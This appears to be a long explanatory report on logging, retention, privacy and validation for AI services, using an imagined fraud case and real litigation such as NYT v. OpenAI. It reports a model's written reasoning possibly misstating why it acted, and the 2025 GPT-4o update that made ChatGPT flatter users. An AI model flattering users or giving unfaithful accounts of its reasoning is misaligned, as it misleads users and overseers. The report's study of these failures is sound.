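Here e_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and h_i is the fingerprint stored with that entry. The system starts from an agreed value, h_0, and hashes it with the first entry to get h_1. It then hashes h_1 with the second entry to get h_2, and so on. To check the log, an auditor repeats the calculation. If someone has changed the score in the second entry, the auditor's h_2 will differ from the stored one. If they have also replaced the stored h_2, the mismatch will appear at h_3, because the system calculated the stored h_3 from the original h_2. To hide the edit, they have to recalculate every later fingerprint.

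To prove that the bank request belongs to the chain ending in the day's last fingerprint, an auditor would need every later entry, which could mean reading 5 million other conversations. A Merkle tree avoids this. The system hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint, called the root, is left. In a tree of eight entries, the proof for entry 3 consists of three other fingerprints: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The auditor combines these with entry 3 and checks that the result equals the root.

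Doubling the number of entries adds one fingerprint to the proof. A proof for ten million entries therefore needs about 24 fingerprints, because 24 doublings allow for 16.8 million entries. The proof takes up 768 bytes, and the auditor does not read anyone else's conversation.

Neither a chain nor a tree prevents a provider that controls the entire log from altering it. The provider could change the score, recalculate everything that depends on it and present a log with no mismatches. Recalculating a day's 80 gigabytes of entries might take an ordinary server a few minutes. The provider could also delete the last thousand entries from a chain, and the rest would still pass the check.

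An outside party, such as a regulator, a commercial timestamping service or a public register, therefore has to hold the latest root fingerprint. If the provider sends out a new root every hour, it cannot alter entries from earlier hours without contradicting a root that it cannot change. It can still alter entries that no published root covers yet, which means up to about 417,000 requests if it sends a root every hour and about 7,000 if it sends one every minute. Each root is only 32 bytes and does not let the outside party read the conversations. Sending the root to two parties who compare what they receive also prevents the provider from keeping a different version of the log for each of them.

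Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that stores events in a hash chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. Developers can attach it to common training and web-server software with a few lines of code, and managers can enter approvals without changing the application. The library shows that such a log is practical to build, but it is weaker evidence that one would work in a large service, because the paper's cases are hypothetical and the library covers only part of the proposed design. The library's simple chain could not constrain the log's owner without outside timestamping, which the design allows for.

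For live requests, the library stores fingerprints of the input and output, and can also store a short preview. Fingerprints protect privacy, but they are weak evidence because a small edit to the text can stop them from matching. If the fraudster replaced "Dear customer" with the teacher's name before sending the email, the email's fingerprint would no longer match the one in the log.

A log can also be incomplete or false from the start. Every fingerprint would still match if the software never wrote an entry for the bank request, or if it recorded that the classifier had run when it had not. Outside fingerprints prove only that nobody has changed the entries since the provider sent the fingerprints out.

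The provider can reduce this gap by numbering each request before the model receives it, so that a missing entry shows up as a skipped number. It can also compare the log with records that other teams keep for their own purposes. If the provider billed for 10 million requests and the log has 9,998,200 entries, 1,800 are missing. These checks catch faults and careless omissions, but a provider that controls both the log and the billing records could falsify them.

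Signed receipts would be harder to evade. With each reply, the service could send the customer the fingerprint of the log entry, and the customer could later demand proof that the entry is in the tree. This would help an honest business customer in a dispute with the provider, but it would help the police less, because a fraudster has no reason to keep the receipt.

### How much to log

A typical entry for a short text conversation might take up 8 kilobytes, roughly 1,300 English words. A long agent session, with all the files and web pages the agent read, might take up 800 kilobytes. The table multiplies these sizes by the imaginary service's 10 million requests a day, at an assumed storage price of $20 per terabyte per month. It leaves out the cost of backups, search indexes and staff.

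| Traffic | Per day | Over 180 days | Monthly cost of storing 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only short conversations | 80 gigabytes | 14.4 terabytes | $288 |
| 5 per cent long agent sessions | 476 gigabytes | 85.7 terabytes | $1,714 |
| Only long agent sessions | 8 terabytes | 1.44 petabytes | $28,800 |

A provider that serves 10 million text requests a day cannot plausibly claim that it can't afford to store the logs. Agents increase the storage needed, because in the second row they make up 5 per cent of requests but 84 per cent of the data. Even so, searching the log, securing it and dealing with the privacy risks of holding so many conversations probably cost more than storing it. According to the ISO/IEC draft, logging can also slow a system down.

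Full logging keeps everything about every request. It is the only method that reliably preserves evidence of events nobody recognised as important at the time, as with the bank email.

Sampled logging keeps a random share of requests. A 1 per cent sample of the imaginary service's traffic contains 100,000 requests a day, which is enough to measure how often common events happen. If 1 per cent of replies contain a certain error, the estimate from the sample will usually fall between 0.94 and 1.06 per cent. But the sample has a 99 per cent chance of missing the bank request. Even if a gang sent 200 fraudulent requests in a day, the sample would have a 13 per cent chance of missing all of them.

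Sampling individual requests also works poorly for agents, because it would keep scattered steps from thousands of tasks but hardly any complete tasks. The provider should sample whole tasks instead. It must select them randomly, in a way staff cannot influence, and log the sampling rate and any changes to it so that an auditor can work out what the sample represents.

Triggered logging keeps full details only when an event specified in advance happens. The ISO/IEC draft groups possible triggers by source: normal operation (such as a software error or a user's request), automated monitoring (such as signs of an attack or of model drift) and human oversight. It also allows the logging frequency to change, for instance to rise during a cyberattack. Triggers save space, but they miss whatever the mechanism that sets them off fails to detect. If the imaginary service saved the full text only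 of requests that its classifier refused, it would have no record of the bank email, which the classifier let through.

A provider could combine these methods by keeping a 500-byte entry for every request, with the account, time, versions and scores but no text. It could add the full text for a 1 per cent sample and for the 2 per cent of requests that look most suspicious. This would take about 7.4 gigabytes a day instead of 80. Saving text at a lower score than the one that triggers a refusal, say 0.30, would have preserved the bank email. It would also preserve more innocent conversations, so storage space is not the only consideration.

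The provider needs a plan for when logging fails. The ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to specify how the system reacts to failures, for example when the memory for logs is full. The service could stop answering, which would anger its users, or continue without a record, which would give an attacker a reason to fill the log before misusing the service. A chat service might reasonably continue and record how long the gap lasted, but an agent that can move money should probably stop.

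### Why rerunning a request may not reproduce the reply

An investigator with a complete log entry can try to reproduce the email by rerunning the request. The model chooses tokens at random, but the recorded temperature and seed can reproduce those choices if the software applies the seed to each request separately. Tool calls may also return different results the second time, so the investigator should feed in the stored search results instead of running a new search.

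A model's reply to the same prompt can vary even at a temperature of zero, when it always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to the way servers group requests. The grouping can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and that order can affect the total because computers keep a limited number of digits. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1.

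Servers process several users' requests together in a batch to use their chips efficiently. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, and it may change the order in which the software adds numbers, which slightly changes the probabilities that the model computes. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one is chosen, and every later token then builds on a different text. The bank email could therefore have depended, in a small way, on how many other people were using the service at 14:02.

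Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in September 2025. It ran the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The model was a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and the replies matched for the first 102 tokens, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. A short answer might therefore look stable even if a long one does not.

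The lab fixed this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. However, a task that had taken 26 seconds now took 42, according to the forum summary.

Later work reduced this slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, with an average slowdown of about 34 per cent, compared with about 62 per cent for the original. In one test, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in the new mode. The SGLang version also gives each request its own seed, so replies can be repeatable at temperatures above zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that both measures are necessary because the seed fixes the random draws and the batch remedy removes the numerical differences.

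A slowdown of a third is still a lot for a service with 10 million requests a day, and LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Another project, LLM-42, applies the guarantee only to requests that need it, so the overhead grows roughly with their share of the traffic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites these projects as evidence that exact reproduction is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

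For an audit, however, the provider must have switched the remedy on before the incident. If it is used only afterwards, the reruns will match one another but may not match a reply the service produced in normal mode. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that results can differ between chips and software versions, so the provider should log both.

The provider should therefore store the output itself rather than rely on recreating it. Reruns are still useful for estimating how likely a reply was. If 700 out of 1,000 reruns produce a usable bank email, Tuesday's reply was normal behaviour for that system. If only one does, either the reply was rare or the log records the wrong version or settings.

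An investigator can also run the logged email through the stored model and check the probability it assigns to each token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured numerical variation across several chips, models and batch sizes, and found it significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible for those close to 0 or 1. Numerical noise is therefore a poor explanation if the logged email contains several tokens with probabilities close to 0. Someone may have edited the text, or a different model may have written it.

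Many models also write out reasoning before they answer or act. This text is worth logging where the provider has it, since it can point to a misunderstood instruction or a suspicious web page. But it is an incomplete record of why the model acted, because a model can leave out something that influenced its answer or give a plausible explanation that does not match the computation behind it. An auditor should use the reasoning to form hypotheses, then test them against the inputs, the tool calls and reruns with one element changed. Ojewale and colleagues similarly note that audit trails as a whole establish the order of events but not that one event caused another.

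### The logging standards in preparation

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically but leaves most of the details open. Two technical standards should fill them in. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes how to log, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 refers to it and connects it to the Act. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Adam Leon Smith (2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour that saves the two standards organisations from duplicating work.

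Under ISO/IEC 24970, a log entry can contain a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. The provider must choose which events to log according to risk and justify its criteria in its documentation. The standard does not set a fixed format, so two chat services could both follow it and keep very different logs.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, shows that the draft pays close attention to malfunctions. The required information includes error codes, the operation that failed, any retries and the steps taken to recover. Those details would help a hospital whose system crashed, but they would be little help with the bank email, because nothing malfunctioned when the service wrote the letter the user asked for. A provider concerned about misuse will have to give more weight to the draft's triggers for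 logging user requests and their outcomes.

The European draft, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, sets a clearer test for whether a log is good enough. An authority or the provider must be able to use the log to reconstruct how the system was working, and to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft also counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event. A safety classifier's failure to run could therefore qualify for logging, although many systems record only what did happen.

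Neither standard was final when Smith described their progress in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives it the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still labels the European version a final draft. prEN 18229-1 went to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists its publication date as 30 May 2027.

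This is later than the standards organisations had planned. In October 2025, they adopted special measures to finish the AI Act standards by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first of them, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026, and the EU cited it in its Official Journal that October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A provider that follows a cited standard can presume that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. If the logging standard appears on schedule and is also cited about three months later, providers will have roughly three more months before the first high-risk rules apply on 2 December 2027. They would therefore be wise to design their logs from the drafts.

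The European draft may also require some providers to keep logs for longer than the Act's minimum of six months. Providers are to consider whether the harm in each hazardous situation is irreversible. If it is, they must keep the logs long enough for people to identify the harm and trace its cause. Six months would be far too short for a tool that helps doctors read scans, because a missed tumour may come to light only years later.

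## Keeping records without exposing users

The longer a provider keeps its logs, the more information it holds about people who have done nothing wrong. The day someone requested the bank email, other users of the imaginary service described symptoms they had not mentioned to a doctor, and a lawyer pasted in an unannounced merger agreement. After 30 days, the service holds 300 million requests. The police may need only one of them, but nobody knows which one until a victim comes forward.

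Anyone who can open the log can misuse it. An employee might look up a former partner, or a thief might copy the whole database. In a divorce, a husband's lawyer might demand the wife's chats. OpenAI (2026) publishes a procedure for lawyers who want a user's data in civil cases, and says it will notify the user before disclosing the data where this is legally possible and appropriate.

### The legal limits on keeping logs

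The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most of these logs, because a conversation that the provider can link to a person is personal data even if the log identifies the account only by a code. Under purpose limitation, a provider must collect data for a stated purpose and may not reuse them for an incompatible one. If it keeps logs to catch fraud, it cannot quietly use them to target adverts. Under data minimisation, it may hold only the data that the purpose requires, and a related rule limits how long it may keep them in a form that identifies people.

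People can also demand that a provider delete their data, for instance when the provider no longer needs it. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024. The company completed 739,248 of them at least in part.

Providers can still keep safety logs under the GDPR. A provider may process data for its legitimate interests, and the regulation's recitals give fraud prevention and network security as examples. It has to show that it needs the log, that no less intrusive log would do, and that users' interests do not outweigh its own. A legal duty to keep records, such as the AI Act's six-month rule for high-risk systems, is a separate ground for processing. The right to erasure does not apply where the provider needs the data to meet a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim. Once the provider knows the bank email is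 evidence, it can therefore refuse the fraudster's request to erase it.

Keeping a conversation that nobody has flagged is harder to justify. The provider has to argue that it must keep everyone's conversations because it cannot tell which will matter, and that argument gets weaker the longer it keeps them. Health details need a further justification, such as explicit consent or a legal claim, because the GDPR gives them special protection. This problem isn't limited to medical products, because people also mention their health when asking for help with things like a letter to their landlord.

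The provider usually handles a business customer's data on the customer's behalf and may act only on the customer's instructions. If a hospital's contract requires deletion after a week, the provider needs its own legal basis to keep a copy longer for safety purposes.

### What the main providers keep

The table compares terms that the three companies had published by late 2025. OpenAI's terms come from *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). Providers revise these terms often, so an auditor should check which version applied on the day in question.

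| Type of data | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same, but up to five years for chats that the user allows it to train on | 18 months by default, or up to 72 hours if the user turns history off |
| Business requests through an API | 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days for abuse monitoring on the Gemini API |
| Flagged or reviewed content | Longer where law or security requires it | Up to two years for the text and seven for the classifier's scores | Up to three years for consumer chats that human reviewers have seen |
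| Zero data retention | No prompts or outputs | No prompts or outputs, with exceptions for law and misuse, but it keeps classifier results | Available to some business customers |

For consumer chats, the result is rather perverse. The provider may hold years of conversations from an ordinary user who never deletes anything, but if a fraudster deletes the bank request straight away, it is gone after 30 days unless the provider has flagged it. If the teacher goes to the police in the sixth week, the police can't recover the deleted request from the provider unless it was flagged.

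Providers keep flagged content longer, but sometimes only part of it. Anthropic deletes a flagged conversation after two years but may keep the classifier's score for longer. It could then show that the classifier had flagged the conversation, but nobody could check whether the flag was justified. Google separates the chats its reviewers have seen from the user's account, so an investigator could read what someone wrote but couldn't establish who wrote it.

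The 30-day limit on API logs also hinders validation. A business customer that notices in March that its answers got worse in January can't compare them with earlier ones unless it kept its own copies. For ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI lets the customer's administrators set the retention period, so a company under investigation may already have legitimately deleted its staff's conversations.

Under a zero data retention contract, the provider cannot later reconstruct past requests. It can still run a classifier on each request and block it in real time. But if the classifier misses the bank email, the provider cannot recheck it later with a better one. Nor can it easily spot a gang that spreads a fraud over 50 harmless-looking requests. Only the customer can supply the missing records, and the customer may be committing the fraud. Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement for Fable 5 ruled out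 zero data retention contracts for that model.

### The New York Times and the ChatGPT logs

A court can override a provider's promise to delete records. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations later joined the case. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

In January 2025, the plaintiffs asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting chats. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to order OpenAI to keep every chat but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise those that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. It never told the court whether it would keep those chats voluntarily, and Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed it to keep and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order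 applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

According to Lightcap, this affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and most API customers. The court left out ChatGPT Enterprise. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the plaintiffs had named.

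The parties also fought over how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The plaintiffs first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. They later asked for 120 million and then accepted 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) that the 20 million were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed.

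OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the plaintiffs' own account, only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, could be relevant to their claim of verbatim copying. It called the order one of the largest transfers of private personal information a federal court had ever required. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the company argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

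Wang reasoned that even chats without the plaintiffs' articles could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she considered sufficient: cutting the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and limiting how the parties could use the evidence through a protective order. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

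OpenAI had produced the sample three weeks earlier, with 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang called the result "unusable", and the company supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. On 9 March, she ordered it to hand over 88 million more conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these predated OpenAI's filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles.

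In a motion for sanctions that July, The New York Times (2026) and the other plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had held 78 million de-identified conversations since June 2023, while telling the court how hard it would be to prepare 20 million. They also alleged that it had deleted billions of chats, some of them after the order of 13 May, and had compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them. They said OpenAI had replaced about a tenth of the sample because of deletions and a processing error, and they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI answered that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

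OpenAI has since relied on the conversations it called irrelevant. In OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its expert reports only 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million logs, a rate of 0.00012 per cent. The Times' own expert analysis gave 0.00011 per cent. Calculating either rate required the irrelevant conversations as well as the relevant ones. But the count is so low that another 24 cases among the 2 million or so conversations OpenAI replaced would double the rate, and people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall may have been more likely than others to delete their chats.

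As of 2 November 2026, the court had not ruled on fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), and there was no reported decision on sanctions.

### How often governments ask for user data

OpenAI separates requests for account details, such as names and payment information, from requests for the content of conversations. Emergency requests concern a danger of death or serious physical injury.

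| Period | Account details | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The figures for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Requests for account details and for content both rose about elevenfold in 18 months, although 794 requests in half a year is still small for a service with a billion weekly users. The counts alone don't show how much of the rise comes from user growth and how much from more police forces knowing they can request this data.

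In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account details, 62 of 75 requests for content and one of 10 emergency requests. The figures don't include how often it had already deleted the data police wanted, which would be the most useful number for auditing its retention periods. They also exclude US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for that half-year was 0 to 249.

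Anthropic received far fewer requests in the same months, with 20 for account details and two for content. It also reported seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts. Under US law, the police can use such a request to have a company keep an account's data for 90 days while they get a warrant. If a provider deletes logs after 30 days, the police may need to send a preservation request so that the logs still exist when they get the warrant.

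### Codes instead of names

The log entry for the bank request identifies the account as U-7F3A. How well such a code protects the user depends on how the provider made it. If the code is a plain hash of the user's email address, anyone with a list of addresses could hash each one and look for a match. A keyed hash mixes in a secret number, the key, so only someone who has the key can repeat the calculation. The provider can give the key to a separate team or an outside trustee, who identifies one account at a time after a documented request. An auditor can then check how often staff asked for names and why.

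Replacing names with codes does not protect users if the text identifies them. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by 650,000 people, with numbers in place of names. Reporters from The New York Times soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Chats tend to be longer and more personal than searches, and people paste in whole CVs. Software can remove names and addresses, but it can easily remove the evidence too, as OpenAI's 19 billion redactions show. The plaintiffs complained that even the later version hid their own names and web domains, which they needed to search for.

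Removing an entry from a tamper-evident log looks like tampering. To allow erasure without removing entries, the provider can encrypt the text of each request with a separate key and build the hash tree from the encrypted text. Destroying a request's key then makes its text unreadable, while the tree still passes every check. Hashing the readable text would be less safe, because an outsider could guess a short message, hash the guess and compare the result with the hash in the log.

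### Short retention with holds

A provider can delete most conversations quickly and place a hold on any that a classifier, a victim or the police have flagged. This protects most users most of the time, but it preserves only conversations flagged before they are due for deletion. A hold that covered only refused requests would not have preserved the bank email.

Lowering the score at which a classifier flags a conversation can catch more misuse, but it can also put more harmless conversations on hold. If a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day, each in a separate conversation, and its classifier wrongly flags only one in 1,000, about 10,000 innocent conversations would be put on hold every day. If each hold lasts two years, about 7.3 million would eventually be on hold at once. A human reviewer could release some of them early, but would have to read them first. It is therefore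 better for a hold based only on a score to expire automatically after a short period unless a reviewer confirms the misuse.

### What Clio can and cannot show

Many audit questions are about how people use a tool overall rather than about any particular person. A regulator may want to know whether people increasingly use a chatbot for medical advice, and answering that does not require reading a named user's chats. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for such questions.

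*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, outlines Clio's main steps. A model first describes some aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and is instructed to leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions and removes groups with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. A model summarises each remaining group, and another grades the summary for privacy from 1 (direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (only general details). The original system also arranges the groups into a hierarchy for staff to browse.

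Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio reconstructed the topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can measure common uses, but invented conversations may be tidier than real ones.

Clio's summaries would not help the teacher. The request for the bank email would probably end up in a large group called something like "drafting polite business letters", with no way to trace it back to the account. If a gang had sent 40 distinctive requests, Clio would remove their group altogether because it fell below the minimum of 50, the same rule that keeps one patient's rare disease private.

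The minimum also assumes that the members of a group are strangers to one another. Suppose someone knows that a neighbour has asked about an unusual illness. They could write 49 similar conversations from many accounts, so that the neighbour's is the only real one in a group of 50, and then look in the summary for details they didn't write. The remaining safeguards are the models that remove identifying details and grade the summary, and both can make mistakes.

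### Services that cannot read their users' prompts

Some services run the model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The user's device first checks which software the enclave is running, using a signed statement called an attestation. It then encrypts the request so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The enclave decrypts the request, runs the model, encrypts the reply and erases its working memory. The operator may see when a request arrived and how large it was, but not its contents.

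Apple promises that it cannot read requests sent to its Private Cloud Compute (2024). Meta and Google promise the same for Private Processing for WhatsApp (2025) and Private AI Compute (2025), although the three systems' hardware designs differ. Apple also routes requests through an outside relay so that it cannot connect them to a user's internet address.

These designs make validation easier for an auditor but tracking much harder. Users can get better evidence of which software handled a request than an ordinary chat service offers. But if that software wrote the bank email, the provider would have no prompt or reply to give the police, and perhaps no account details. A court order to preserve logs would be as ineffective as it was with zero data retention.

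The provider can recover some oversight without reading chats. It can run a safety classifier inside the enclave to refuse harmful requests, and release only daily totals of refusals. It can also give each user an encrypted log that only the user can open, but like a signed receipt, this doesn't help the victim of a dishonest user. A bolder design would release a conversation to human reviewers when the classifier gives it a very high score. Outsiders can check the enclave's software, so users could at least verify that it follows the rule the provider announced. Many would still see such releases as a broken promise, and the classifier's mistakes would expose innocent people.

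The protection also depends on the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using a device that plugged into the computer's memory and cost less than $1,000 to build. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a data centre's operator has.

### A retention schedule for the imaginary service

The schedule below is for a general chat service outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. It combines codes, short retention and holds.

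| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chats in a user's history | Until the user deletes them, then 30 days | The user wants the history, and the police need time to send a preservation request |
| Full text of API requests | 30 days | Customers can investigate recent faults and keep their own copies for longer |
| Separate safety copy of requests that scored 0.30 or higher | 90 days | Fraud victims may not notice or report a loss for weeks |
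| Confirmed misuse, with account details | Two years after the provider closes the account | Banned users return, and a serious crime may follow much later |
| Entry without text for every request | Two years | Auditors can compare versions, settings and scores with those of a year earlier |
| Keys that link codes to accounts, with a new key each month | 12 months per key | Older entries are needed only for statistics |
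| System prompts, settings and root fingerprints | Ten years | They contain little or no user data and take up little space |
| Anything under a legal hold | Until the hold ends | The law overrides the normal schedule |
| Text from customers with zero data retention | None | The contract forbids it, so the customer must keep any records it may need |

The provider keeps records of confirmed misuse for two years because they may be needed months after it bans an account. OpenAI, for example, had banned the attacker's account months before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. If the service became high-risk, its entries without text would easily meet the six-month minimum, but the provider might have to keep full text for longer than 30 days.

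Under this schedule, the provider would keep the safety copy of the bank email from 10 November 2026 until 8 February 2027. If the teacher complained in January, the provider could put the email on hold and find the account. If she complained in March, the provider would have only an entry showing that U-7F3A sent a request that scored 0.41, and could not prove what the request produced.

The safety copies are the most intrusive part of the schedule. If 2 per cent of requests score 0.30 or higher, the service will hold 18 million copies at any time, most of them of innocent requests. Extending the period from 90 to 180 days would help victims who report late but double that number. The provider should record how long after each misuse the complaint arrived. If nearly all complaints come within 60 days, it can cut the period by a third and delete 6 million copies.

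## Checking that the released system is still the one that was tested

The provider has to check the system's behaviour and its identity separately. A complete log can show that the imaginary service ran model M-14 with configuration C-209 on 10 November, but not whether that combination still gave acceptable answers. An outsider may also doubt that the name in the log matches the model on the machines. A service can get worse for its users while running exactly the model that its provider tested, perhaps because fraudsters have found a new trick or nurses have begun asking it about doses. Its answers can also improve after an unannounced switch to another model.

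### A routine for noticing worse behaviour

The routine starts with fixed version names. Providers often offer a general name that points to the newest version, and a dated name that points to one version until the provider retires it. A customer who tests a tool under the general name can't tell whether a lower score next month comes from a different model. A dated name is of limited use if it covers only the model, so customers also need to see the configuration number.

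Before releasing each change, the provider runs a set of test prompts on the old version and the new one. The people who train the model should never see these prompts, because a model trained on them could score well without having improved. The set should include requests that the service should refuse, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary tasks from each main group of users. The provider should also add new prompts after every failure. After the bank case, the imaginary service would add a few hundred requests for letters about account details, including letters with signs of fraud and letters that a real bank might send.

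Test prompts go out of date as people find new uses for a tool, so the provider also needs a sample of live conversations for people or another model to grade. A purely random sample is wasteful, because if 1 per cent of requests concern medicines, 2,000 conversations will contain only about 20 on that subject. A better method is to sample each important subject separately and weight its results by its share of the traffic.

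In a staged release, the new version handles perhaps 1 per cent of requests for a day, then 10 per cent, then all of them. If a fault ruins one reply in 1,000, the imaginary service will produce about 100 bad replies on the first day instead of 10,000.

Staff who have spent months on a new version tend to find reasons to keep it. The provider should therefore write down in advance which results will lead it to restore the old version, such as a significant fall in correct refusals or a doubling of complaints per million requests. It should also keep the old version ready to run and practise switching back to it.

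### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the old version refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests, and the provider wants to detect whether a new version refuses only 96 per cent. If the imaginary service receives 100,000 harmful requests a day, that drop would double the number it answers, from 2,000 to 4,000.

The provider first chooses how often it will accept each kind of mistake. A significance level of 5 per cent means that the test will raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where nothing has changed. A power of 80 per cent means that it will notice a real fall of this size four times out of five. The number of prompts for each version is then approximately

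n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. With rates of 0.98 and 0.96, the square bracket comes to 0.058 and the denominator to 0.0004, so the provider needs about 1,140 prompts per version, all of them requests that the service should refuse.

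| What the provider wants to detect | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| A fall from 98 to 96 per cent | 1,140 |
| A fall from 98 to 97 per cent | 3,820 |
| A fall from 98 to 96 per cent in any of 20 categories, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm overall | 2,170 in each category |
| A fall from 98 to 96 per cent, comparing the same prompts one by one | About 590 |

The third row is necessary because running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will raise an alarm even though nothing has changed. The last row assumes that the new version does worse on 2.5 per cent of the prompts and better on 0.5 per cent. A paired comparison needs fewer prompts because those on which both versions do equally well or badly provide no information about the difference.

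Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline. If ten changes in a row each lower the refusal rate by 0.3 percentage points, none of the tests is likely to detect the drop, but the rate will have fallen from 98 to 95 per cent. The provider should also compare each new version with the last one that it validated in full.

### Two failures from 2025

The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users went through most of this routine. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when staff tested them alone. One rewarded the model in training for the kind of reply users had given a thumbs-up. According to the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The trial with a small number of users relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching the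 problem.

OpenAI also had no rule for acting on its expert testers' unease. Some safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company used tests for hallucination and deception more to track overall progress. It released the update because the users approved of it, and later said this decision was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version in full, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI didn't say how many users were affected, but the release reached many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users before anyone had studied the results. The company didn't cite privacy limits as a reason for the delay. It promised to treat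 problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking future releases, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

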